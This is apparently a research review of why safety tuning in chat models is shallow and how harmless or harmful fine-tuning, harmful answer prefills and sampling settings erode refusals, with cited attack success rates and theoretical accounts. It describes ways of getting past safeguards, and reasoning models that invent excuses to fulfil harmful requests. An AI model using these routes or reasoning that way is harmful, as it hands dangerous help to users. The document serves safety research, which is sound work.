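Tuning can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. Suppose a model produces that token with probability 0.5 and then completes the harmful answer with probability 0.8. If tuning cuts the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the chance of the harmful answer falls from 40% to 0.08%, but it is still 80% once the first token has been produced.

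Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety tuning had mostly changed how two chat models began their answers to harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of these answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When it was tested on the text of harmful answers, its predictions differed from its base model's mostly at the first few tokens. A chat model from Google's Gemma family showed the same pattern.

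Base models can look safe if their answers begin with a refusal. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests, but the rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". Conversely, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57% of the time when given 40. Fine-tuning the chat model on 100 harmful examples raised its harmfulness rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, with the largest changes in the first few tokens of its answers.

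Ordinary safety data makes this shortcut likely. People who write example refusals don't begin with half a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, so supervised tuning never covers that case. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it has few chances to learn to recover from one.

Qi, Panda and colleagues tested this explanation by adding 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. After this extra tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued a five-token harmful opening 2.8% of the time, down from 42%. A judge preferred its answers to ordinary requests over those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. Shallow refusals therefore come partly from the safety data, and better data can deepen them. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still weakened the improved model's safety,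 though in several cases less than it weakened the original's.

These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and there is less direct evidence on newer ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety of current models as shallow, but cites the 2024 work for this. It also trains a model to assess the request before committing to an answer, and finds that the resulting changes are spread over the whole assessment, not just the first few tokens.

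*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, inserted it partway through harmful answers, and examined the network's internal state at that point. The state differed between harmful and harmless answers, and the difference was clearer further into the answer. The network's internal state therefore still contains a signal of harm deep into an answer, but ordinary safety tuning does not reliably make the model stop in response.

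### Revived or learned again

When a behaviour returns after retraining on harmful examples, the model may have learned it from those examples. Some evidence for suppression doesn't involve retraining. Lee and colleagues used no new training data when they lengthened seven keys in GPT-2, so the toxicity must have come from what the network already contained. Supplying the start of a harmful answer also leaves the weights unchanged, but it is weaker evidence because a model that had never seen such text might also continue in the same vein.

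For retraining, the deciding control is a model that never encountered the behaviour. Give it the same retraining, and compare how many steps each model needs to reach the same level. The advantage of the previously exposed model can be written as

$$S = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{tuned}}}{n_{\text{never exposed}}}$$

where each $n$ is a number of training steps. If the tuned model needs 30 steps and the never-exposed model needs 300, $S$ is 0.9 and tuning had mostly suppressed the behaviour. If both need 300, $S$ is zero and tuning had removed it.

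Jain, Kirk and colleagues ran this control with small models that write children's stories. They pretrained some models on stories that included plot twists, then used three fine-tuning methods to stop them from writing twists. They pretrained another model on stories without twists. They then trained all the models to write twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist, for fine-tuning at the higher of two learning rates.

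| Steps of training on twists | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned by filtering out twists | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Tuned by filtering and randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Tuned by filtering and "mix and match" | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Never exposed to twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The version tuned with randomisation gives the fairest comparison, because it started at 12% like the never-exposed model. It reached 56% within 30 steps, while the never-exposed model was still at 44% after 300. On these figures $S$ is above 0.9, which strongly supports suppression. The difference had disappeared after 3,000 steps, so testing only at the end would have missed it.

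The individual percentages are rough. Almost all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories. But all six tuned versions, counting both learning rates, were ahead of the never-exposed model at both 30 and 300 steps, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be chance.

Another way to meet the objection is to retrain on data that doesn't demonstrate the behaviour, as Kaplan did with correct medical advice. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026), researchers train models to misbehave, for instance by cheating with a hint in the prompt, and then try to suppress the behaviour. They retrain some copies on the data that originally caused it and others on up to 6,000 ordinary reasoning examples. If the cheating returns in the second group, the model is unlikely to have learned it from the new data.

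*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a similar pair of tests on a method designed to erase toxic representations. One test retrains the model on samples it was meant to forget, and the other on samples it was meant to keep.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares safety training with unlearning, which is training meant to erase particular content. Using facts about invented authors, the researchers trained some models to decline questions about those facts and put others through unlearning. They then fine-tuned both kinds on text with a similar sentence structure. The models that had learned to decline recovered the facts almost completely within a few steps, while the unlearned models recovered less. Sentence structure alone can't teach a forgotten fact, so the recovered facts were apparently still in the models. But these facts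 were harmless, and a tendency to be abusive may behave differently.

Comparison with models never exposed to dangerous knowledge also suggests that safety tuning suppresses such knowledge rather than removing it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that models pretrained without most text on dangerous biology resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on that subject, whereas safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred.

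The same control gives a less clear answer for compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from another team that had filtered harmful text more generally, and these did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as attempting to comply doesn't require precise knowledge. A model that already follows instructions needs little training to comply with harmful requests, so a quick return of compliance is weak evidence that harmful text in its corpus was responsible. However, the filtered models had probably still seen some harmful text, so they were not a perfect control.

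Rosati and colleagues demonstrated a weakness in the control using O'Brien and colleagues' models. They rescaled some of the filtered model's weights, which changed how fast it learned but left its answers unchanged. After 293 updates on biology questions, the rescaled model's accuracy on those questions was 69.3%, compared with 58.5% without rescaling and 68.9% for the unfiltered model. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it learn more slowly than the original filtered model.

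A difference in learning speed can therefore reflect how a network stores its weights as well as what it has learned. On new questions, the rescaled filtered model still scored 54%, against 60% for the unfiltered one. Filtering may still give some real advantage, but with only three runs per setting, the gap could also be noise. To compare models fairly, researchers should at least look for the fastest way to retrain each one. *DETER* (2026) partly does this by tuning the learning rate before measuring how much retraining a model needs to catch up with an unfiltered one.

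### When suppression is enough

A company that hosts its own model may not care whether a behaviour is suppressed or removed. If nobody outside can change the weights, and the company doesn't retune them, a behaviour that would return after six updates won't return that way. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the host can also screen requests and answers with separate filters. Suppression that holds up under ordinary use may therefore be safe enough for a customer-service model whose weights don't change.

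Suppression can still fail on a hosted model without any retuning. Some services have let users write the beginning of the model's answer, as Anthropic's did when Qi, Panda and colleagues did their work. Others let users control how randomly the model picks its words. By varying these randomness settings, the researchers got harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat to 55% of the test requests, compared with 11% from the model tuned to recover from harmful openings. A host that relies on suppression therefore has to restrict these options or tune its model in this way, and preferably do both.

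The argument also fails once someone tunes the model further. Some hosts let customers fine-tune their own copies, and anyone who downloads an open model can do the same. The software company with ten thousand support conversations needs a model that stays safe after fine-tuning on them, even if none of them is harmful.

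## How much safety is lost when a chat model is tuned on harmless data

Tuning on harmless data often makes a chat model more likely to fulfil harmful requests, but attack success rates after such tuning range from almost 0% to more than 70%. Much of this variation comes from the choice of data, the training settings, and whether the tuning changes all the weights or only trains an adapter. A company therefore can't assume that a published figure applies to its own model.

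### The first clear demonstration

In 2023, Qi and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two datasets that developers were already using. Alpaca has about 50,000 general instructions with answers, and Dolly has about 15,000. The researchers left safety-related questions out of both. They also tuned Llama, with an image encoder attached, on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of conversations about images.

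They trained for one epoch, a single pass through the data. For Llama they used the officially recommended settings, while OpenAI's tuning service let customers choose only the number of epochs. They gave each model their 330 harmful requests before and after tuning, with the same system prompt and no randomness in word choice. The table shows the share of answers that got the worst score, 5 out of 5.

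| Tuning data | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% | – | – |

After tuning on Alpaca, Llama fully satisfied 53 of the 330 requests (16%), up from 1. The standard error of that rate is about two percentage points, so random variation in the choice of requests could explain the four-point gap between Alpaca and Dolly, but not the rise.

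After tuning on Alpaca, Llama's answers had an average score of only 1.79. If 16.1% of them scored 5, the rest averaged about 1.2, close to the safest score. The tuned model therefore mostly either complied fully or stayed safe. Deliberate tuning on harmful data weakens safeguards far more.

Qi and colleagues then varied the learning rate and batch size when tuning Llama on Alpaca. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size is the number of examples used for each update. Raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and cutting the batch size from 128 to between 16 and 64 generally made the loss of safety worse. A company with one small graphics processor may well choose a small batch to fit the job into memory.

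The loss also varied by subject. Requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were more likely to get harmful answers than requests in other categories. Each category has only 30 requests, but the pattern appeared in both models and with every harmless dataset. The developers' safety data may have covered these subjects less well, or the pretraining corpora may have presented them differently. A test that leaves out these four categories would understate the loss.

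### Toxic language after light tuning

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, measured toxic language instead of compliance. They tuned six small chat models from Google, Meta and Microsoft on Dolly, using LoRA for one epoch. Each model then continued 2,400 prompts: 1,000 random ones from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 rated severely toxic in the same collection, and 400 about race, gender, age or religion. A continuation counted as toxic if a hate-speech classifier scored it above 0.5.

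| Share of toxic continuations | Base model | Chat model | Chat model after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | – | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | – | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Five of the six models became more toxic after tuning, and the change in Llama 2 was too small to distinguish from zero. The two Gemma models had the lowest toxicity rates before tuning and the largest increases after it, and one of them ended up more toxic than its base model. Rates across the six models ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% before tuning and from 5.8% to 8.8% after it, so a low rate at release was a poor guide to the rate after tuning.

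The totals overstate how often an ordinary user would see toxic text, because over 40% of the prompts were severely toxic. On the random prompts, Gemma-2B's rate of toxic output rose from 0.5% to 3.7%.

Hawkins and colleagues also tested 12 versions of these models that other people had tuned and published on Hugging Face. A version of Gemma-2B for customer support had a toxicity rate of 2.4%, compared with 1.1% for the original. On severe prompts, the rate was 7.2% for the original Llama 3.1, 10.2% for a Chinese version and 5.7% for a German one.

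Even a version's stated purpose was a poor guide to its rate. A Llama 2 model tuned specifically to remove its restrictions had a rate of 10.0%, up from 6.3%, while a Gemma model tuned for the same purpose had a rate of 0.8%, barely above the original's 0.6%. The researchers couldn't see exactly what data or methods most of the developers had used. None of the 12 versions came with published safety results, so anyone downloading one would have had to run the tests themselves.

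### Newer open models

In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues reported much larger drops in refusal after tuning on much less data. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, then tested them on the harmful requests from Qi and colleagues, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Each figure after tuning is an average of two training runs.

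| Attack success rate | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, all weights tuned | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5, all weights tuned | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Tuning all the weights on 100 harmless Alpaca examples was enough to make both models comply with most harmful requests. Using 100 Dolly examples instead also led to high compliance rates, 66.9% for Llama and 73.6% for Qwen. With LoRA, 100 examples caused no measurable loss of safety. After 5,000, Llama had lost much of its safety and Qwen hardly any. The software company has ten thousand conversations and would probably use LoRA, so the last column is more relevant to it. The two models differ by 36 points in that column.

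Extra safety tuning beforehand gave little protection. Guo and colleagues first tuned a copy of Llama on 256 safety examples, which reduced its attack success rate to zero. After tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the rate was 85.7%, higher than for the copy without the extra safety tuning. With 10,000 safety examples instead of 256, the rate after the Alpaca tuning was 59.6%. A perfect safety score at release is therefore weak evidence that a model will stay safe after further tuning.

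These results are far worse than the 16.1% for Llama 2, but they are weak evidence that newer models are more fragile, because the training was also harsher. Guo and colleagues ran five epochs with a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 20. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 2's safety also collapsed early in training at this learning rate and did not recover.

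Comparing models within one study is more useful than comparing them across studies. After ordinary tuning on Dolly, Kim and colleagues measured attack success rates of 16.0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 49.0% for Phi-3 and 63.5% for Qwen2.5-3B. The two newer models have about half as many parameters as Llama 2 or fewer, so differences in size or in attack success rates before tuning could explain some of the gap.

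Tuning on narrow data can also weaken safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became substantially less safe after LoRA tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Kaplan ran a small test on Qwen3.5-9B, the newest model in any of these experiments. With reasoning switched off, tuning on correct medical advice reduced its refusals more than it reduced those of the older Llama 3.1 8B.

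These results don't suggest that newer open models lose less safety than Llama 2 did. But the models tested have at most nine billion parameters, and most date from 2024, so they are a weak basis for predictions about the largest open models of late 2026.

### Models trained to reason

Developers often train a chat model further on mathematics, code or science problems to turn it into a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, compared open reasoning models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters with the models they were made from. On 313 harmful requests, attack success rates were below 5% for the original models and 60% to 95% for the reasoning models.

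The loss occurred with supervised tuning, with reinforcement learning, and with a combination of the two. In one family of models, 1,000 training examples were enough to cause it. In 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, the chain of thought contained an excuse that the user had not offered. For example, when asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences.

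When Yong and Bach asked the reasoning models directly whether each request was safe, the models correctly called it unsafe 95% to 99% of the time. They could still recognise harm but no longer reliably refused harmful requests.

The high rates partly reflect a loose criterion, because any answer that scored 2 or more out of 5 for harmfulness counted as a success. But the earlier versions had rates below 5% by the same measure, so the criterion can't account for the whole increase. The researchers also fixed the chain of thought at 500 tokens, and a longer one might have led to a different answer.

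Kaplan's results seem to show the opposite, since switching on reasoning hid most of the damage in his models. This may be because his tuning examples contained only answers, whereas training on worked solutions changes the reasoning itself. A company that tunes a reasoning model should therefore test it with reasoning on and off, whichever kind of data it used.

### Tuning through a hosted service

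When a company tunes a model through its developer's service, the developer can add safeguards the customer never sees. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's service to tune GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly, with 14,624 examples from each and five epochs of training. The tuned models fulfilled fewer harmful requests than the original. The researchers repeated the Alpaca tuning with five random seeds, which set the random choices made during training, and got the same result on average.

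Qi and colleagues found the opposite on the same service with GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI had probably improved its safeguards in the meantime, since the log of each tuning job recorded a check against the company's usage policies before the model became available. The model had also changed, and outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement comes from its weights and how much from the moderation around it.

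The tuned models were better in some respects, but when they did fulfil a request for hate speech, the answer was sometimes more toxic than the original model's. One answer threatened to kill the reader for voting. A company that counted only refusals would have missed the increased toxicity of these answers.

OpenAI is now closing the service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used the service lost access on May 7, 2026, and remaining customers won't be able to start new tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. OpenAI is also scheduled to shut down tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on October 23, 2026, after which outside researchers can no longer repeat the 2023 experiment. Customers who want to keep tuning will need another host or an open model, and will be responsible for any extra safeguards.

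### What can inflate or hide the loss

Tuning on harmless data can reduce safety more than necessary if the training settings are poor. When tuning Llama 2 on Dolly, Kim and colleagues cut the attack success rate from 16.0% to 4.6% by choosing better settings, and the model's score for following ordinary instructions rose slightly. The rate fell from 63.5% to 13.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.0% to 18.3% for Phi-3. Finding such settings took many trial runs, which a small company may not be able to afford.

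Those gains are probably somewhat exaggerated. All three models scored 5 to 9 points lower on complicated but harmless prompts after the change in settings, so some of the gain may come from the models refusing more requests of all kinds. Fraser and colleagues point out that a model that refused every request would score perfectly on any safety test but be useless.

The data matters as much as the settings. Kim and colleagues also tuned Llama 2 on 50,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, and measured an attack success rate of only 0.19%. By contrast, *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which tuning on harmless examples deliberately chosen for their resemblance to harmful ones degraded safety. An average safety loss for "harmless data" therefore means little unless we know which data were used.

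The method used to score answers can also distort the measured loss of safety. Keyword matching, a common method, counts an answer as safe if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot" and as harmful otherwise, even if the answer is nonsense. Kim and colleagues say in one place that their 16.0% figure for Llama 2 came from keyword matching and in another that it came from a language-model judge, so it is unclear what the figure measures.

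A judge that reads the whole answer can still count a failed attack as a success. In one test by Fraser and colleagues, a user asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law at Easter dinner. One tuned model replied that the economy would be a disaster, and the judge marked the request as fulfilled. The judge gave the same mark to another model that listed crude insults.

The system prompt can change a model's safety score without any tuning. Untuned GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmfulness rate of 1.8%, 4.5% or 5.5% in different experiments by Qi and colleagues, who attribute the differences to the system prompts. To keep this from affecting their comparisons, they used the same prompt before and after tuning. The chat template, the fixed markup that indicates where each speaker's turn begins, can also affect safety scores. If a developer tests the original model with one template and the tuned model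 with another, the difference in scores will include the effect of the template.

Chance affects results more than most single-run experiments suggest. Fraser and colleagues tuned two small open models with five different random seeds, keeping the data and settings the same. In the most extreme case, a model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. They call the models instruction-tuned, but the paper's links lead to repositories named after the base versions. The reported increases in harmful requests fulfilled may therefore not show a loss of safety tuning, though the variation between runs is still informative.

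A single model's answers to the same request can differ just as much. One tuned model, when asked for something cruel to say to Asian students, rebuked the user on one attempt and wrote a xenophobic attack on another. A company that tests each request only once could easily see only the rebuke.

Damage to a model's general abilities can raise or lower its measured harmfulness rate. Qi and colleagues found that training on Alpaca for more epochs did not necessarily raise the rate, and suggest that overfitting had also made the model worse at answering harmful requests. Keyword matching would overstate the rate, because it counts any answer without a refusal as harmful, even a garbled one.

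Guo and colleagues also tested their models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Llama 3.1 scored 68.6% before tuning and 28.0% after they tuned all its weights on 5,000 examples, so many of the answers that the judge called unsafe may have been useless to a criminal. The LoRA version is better evidence of a real loss of safety, because it still scored 65.3% but its attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 44.8%.

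## Why harmless data weakens safety

On a simple geometric argument, harmless tuning should hardly affect safety. A model with 7 billion weights can change in 7 billion independent directions. Suppose that its refusals depend on only 1,000 of them, and that tuning on harmless data moves the weights in a random direction. Write that movement as a vector $g$ of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. Its squared components add up to 1, and by symmetry each has an expected value of $1/d$. The expected share of the squared length that falls within $k$ chosen directions is therefore

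$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Pg\|^2 = \frac{k}{d} = \frac{1{,}000}{7{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00000014$$

where $P$ keeps only the part of the movement within those directions. That is one part in seven million. Yet harmless tuning can raise attack success rates by tens of percentage points.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, turn this argument into a theorem before rejecting its assumptions. They measure safety by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers, and assume that the original chat model answers ideally. A small change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, then reduces safety by about

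$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ records how strongly the model's answers change when the weights move in each direction. A direction is "sharp" if a small movement along it changes the answers a lot. If $k$ directions have sharpness $\lambda$, the rest have none, and the update has length $\eta$ and a random direction, the expected loss is

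$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta u] \approx \frac{\eta^2 \lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{k}{d}$$

In the example, this loss is one seven-millionth of what the same update would cause if it lay entirely within the 1,000 safety directions.

The evidence contradicts the random model. Springer and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which refusals dropped sharply within five updates on ordinary instructions. Their own tests show that the choice of harmless data also matters, whereas under the random model, updates of similar size should all be about equally safe. They scored Qwen3-1.7B's answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5. The average rose from 1.24 to 2.07 after LoRA tuning on summaries of conversations, and to 3.63 after tuning on 100 school maths problems.

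Another cited study found that deleting a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while deleting a random 3% had little effect. This is weaker evidence against the random model, because that model already assumes that safety depends on a few directions.

### An update that bends towards safety

Springer and colleagues propose a three-part "Alignment Instability Condition" as an alternative to random movement. Let $\theta^*$ be the original weights and $g$ the gradient of the loss on the new data at those weights.

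1. Safety is sensitive to only a few directions, so $F$ has a few large values and the rest are close to zero.
2. The gradient starts out almost perpendicular to those directions: $\|Pg\| \le \varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$.
3. The gradient turns towards them as the weights move: $\|F^{1/2}P\,\nabla g\, g\| \ge \gamma$. The product $\nabla g\, g$ measures how much the gradient changes along its own path.

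After training for a time $t$, the weights have moved by

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g\, g + O(t^3)$$

The $-t\,g$ term adds almost nothing in the safety directions, because the gradient began perpendicular to them. The $t^2$ term does add something. Weighted by sharpness, the movement into the safety directions is at least about $\gamma t^2/2$, and the loss of safety is half the square of that:

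$$\Delta u \gtrsim \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\gamma^2 t^4}{8}$$

Doubling the training time multiplies this loss by 16, so a model could seem safe for many updates and then deteriorate quickly, even though the underlying change is smooth.

However, the proof has a gap. The quadratic formula for $\Delta u$ leaves an error that is cubic in the length of the whole update, so it is of order $t^3$. Early in training, $t^3$ is larger than $t^4$, so the law holds only if that error happens to be small.

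Springer and colleagues also did not measure the bending directly, because doing so takes too much computation for a large model. They confirmed that $F$ has a few dominant directions, then scored how far each finished update extended along them. When they tuned all the weights, this score mostly separated damaging datasets from harmless ones, but with LoRA it did not clearly track harm. The score would also be high if the gradient had pointed into the safety directions from the start, so the experiment can't show that the path bends.

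Tuning on harmless data does not always weaken safety. LLaMA-3.2-3B had an average harmfulness score of 1.11 before tuning and 1.10 after LoRA tuning on either the maths problems or the summaries.

### Conflicting examples or general drift

A simpler explanation, called gradient conflict, is that certain harmless examples push the weights directly against the safety training. If this is right, leaving those examples out should keep the model safe.

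Guo and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 with two ranking methods from earlier research. One compares each Alpaca example's gradient with the gradient of openly harmful examples, and the other identifies outliers among the harmless examples. The team tuned all the model's weights on the 100 examples that each method ranked as least conflicting, and compared the results with tuning on 100 random examples.

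| Attack success rate after tuning | Random examples | Least conflicting, by harmful gradient | Least conflicting, by outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

The rates before tuning were 6.2%, 0% and 0%. For the original model, choosing examples by harmful gradient prevented only about a third of the increase. In one case, the supposedly safest examples did more damage than random ones. So conflict often makes the loss of safety worse, but general drift of the weights can break safety without conflict.

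However, this tuning was harsh enough that training on 100 random examples also cut the original model's score on the MMLU exam from 68.6% to 55.0%. The choice of examples might matter much more with gentler training.

### Resemblance and risk scores

Guo and colleagues' harmful-gradient ranking also measures resemblance, since it picks out harmless examples that affect the weights in the same way as harmful ones. Some researchers think this resemblance explains the damage to safety. A recipe can resemble a harmful example without mentioning poison, because the comparison uses gradients or the network's internal state, not the topic.

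Springer and colleagues' results give this idea mixed support. When they tuned all of LLaMA-3.2-3B's weights on 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful data, its average harmfulness was 3.70, compared with 1.76 for 100 random examples. With LoRA, average harmfulness was lower for the chosen examples (1.18) than for the random ones (1.31).

If resemblance drives the damage, it should also rank examples in the middle of the range correctly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tested this and proposed a score of their own. They tuned one copy of a model on unsafe answers and trained another with DPO to prefer safe ones. The changes in the weights gave them a "danger" direction and a "safety" direction. For a training example $z$, they calculated the update $\Delta W_m(z)$ that a single training step would make to each weight matrix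 $m$. The risk score is

$$\text{risk}(z) = \sum_m \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\|\Delta W_m(z)\|},\; \hat V^{\text{danger}}_m - \hat V^{\text{safety}}_m \right\rangle$$

The brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. $\hat V$ is a direction scaled to length 1. An example scores high if it moves the weights more towards danger than towards safety. Dividing by the update's length keeps short answers from dominating the ranking, since they tend to produce large gradients.

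Wang and colleagues took five groups of 1,000 examples from different points in each ranking and tuned a separate model on each group. These are the attack success rates for Qwen3-8B on Dolly:

| Ranking method | Highest risk | High | Middle | Low | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger minus safety | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Resemblance in safety-sensitive layers | 84.2% | 70.9% | 12.7% | 18.9% | 1.1% |
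| Resemblance of internal states | 9.6% | 16.4% | 52.2% | 27.6% | 25.6% |
| Resemblance of gradients | 3.5% | 28.9% | 38.7% | 22.4% | 15.6% |

Across three models, two datasets and two versions of the danger direction, the new score ranked all five groups correctly in 10 of 12 tests. The three resemblance scores did so in only 1 of 18. However, a perfect ranking is a strict requirement. Resemblance in the safety-sensitive layers did not meet this requirement here, but it separated the most and least dangerous groups better than the new score did.

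Risk scores also carry over between models to some extent. With scores calculated on Qwen3-8B, attack success rates for the 32-billion-parameter version ranged from 28.9% for the riskiest group to 2.0% for the safest. On Llama 3.1, the same approach ranked the groups correctly, but even the safest group produced a rate of 28.0%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to drift that builds up over training. As they tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. The model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the weights were moving fastest, then dropped below 1 as the movement slowed. Safety therefore seems to have collapsed only after a certain amount of drift had built up.

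The word "danger" may overstate what this drift means. Wang and colleagues found the danger direction by supervised tuning on questions and answers, so it probably includes changes that any supervised tuning would make. Those shared changes are less able to explain the ranking results, because every group got the same kind of tuning.

Wang and colleagues' safest examples did far less damage than Guo and colleagues' least conflicting ones, which caused the model to comply with more than half of harmful requests. The training method probably accounts for much of the difference. Wang and colleagues mostly used LoRA. When they tuned all the weights, they used a tenth of Guo and colleagues' learning rate, and even the riskiest group of examples raised the attack success rate to only 10.7%. The choice of examples seems to matter most when the training is mild enough that general drift alone doesn't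 break safety.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Guo and colleagues argue that a model tuned on harmless data still recognises harmful requests, but that this recognition no longer leads to a refusal, which they call a failure of routing. If they are right, the model's internal states for harmful and harmless requests should stay distinct after tuning, and refusals should be easy to restore.

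*DataShield* (2026) supports the claim that models still recognise harmful requests after tuning on harmless data. In its experiments, the network's internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separate. The network's signal of harm grew slightly stronger after tuning, but its tendency to comply also grew. Yong and Bach's reasoning models similarly called requests unsafe when asked and then fulfilled them.

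Guo and colleagues also converted Llama 3.1's internal state after each layer into scores for possible next words. After tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, scores for refusal words still rose in the later layers, but scores for compliance words rose earlier and ended up higher.

Refusals were easy to restore. Beginning each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the copy with 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the copy with only 256. The added phrase didn't change the weights, so both copies must still have been able to refuse. This is weaker evidence that they recognised the harm, since even a base model mostly stays safe once its answer opens with a refusal.

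Two of the other tests are less convincing than they look:

- Copying the final layer's state from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the margin between refusal and compliance. But after the final layer, the network only converts its state into word scores. Copying that state would carry over most of the difference between almost any two versions of a model, wherever the difference arose.
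- In one set of final-layer weights, sharpness for refusals rose 11.2-fold after tuning, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. Guo and colleagues calculated sharpness from the gradients of refusal answers. Those gradients are tiny when the model is already almost certain to refuse, and grow when it isn't. The increase could therefore be a result of the lost refusals instead of their cause.

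Routing describes the damage fairly well, but it doesn't explain why tuning on recipes and essay questions would cause it. *Safety Offset Learning* offers one possible reason. Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. If the tuning data includes answers to such requests, the model learns to answer where it would have refused, which is the same change that harmful tuning teaches. The model might learn a narrow exception for those requests, or it might become less inclined to refuse any request, including harmful ones.

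This explanation predicts that harmless data will do more damage if it overrides more of the model's existing refusals, provided the model can't learn a narrow exception instead. Controlled experiments in *Safety Offset Learning* support both parts. The explanation fits cases where someone tunes an overcautious model to be more helpful. But chat models rarely refuse school maths problems, so something else must explain most of the damage from maths data.

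### The pull back towards pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe elasticity, the tendency of a tuned model to return to what it learned in pretraining after further training. They attribute this to the pretraining corpus being so much larger than the tuning data.

Their theorem treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits, so how well it compresses a dataset is a measure of how well it has learned it. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining corpus, $D_2$ the safety data and $D_3$ a small amount of new data. Write $c_1$ and $c_2$ for how badly the model fits the corpus and the safety data, after an adjustment that makes the two comparable. Then

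$$\frac{dc_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(r\,\frac{dc_1}{dl}\right), \qquad r = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \quad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". As the model trains on new data, its fit to the safety data worsens about $r$ times as fast as its fit to the pretraining corpus, where $r$ is the ratio of the corpus's size to that of the safety data. With 5 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 5 billion of safety data, $r$ is 1,000. Ji and colleagues compare this to a stiff spring and a weak one joined end to end, where pulling on the pair stretches the weak one far more.

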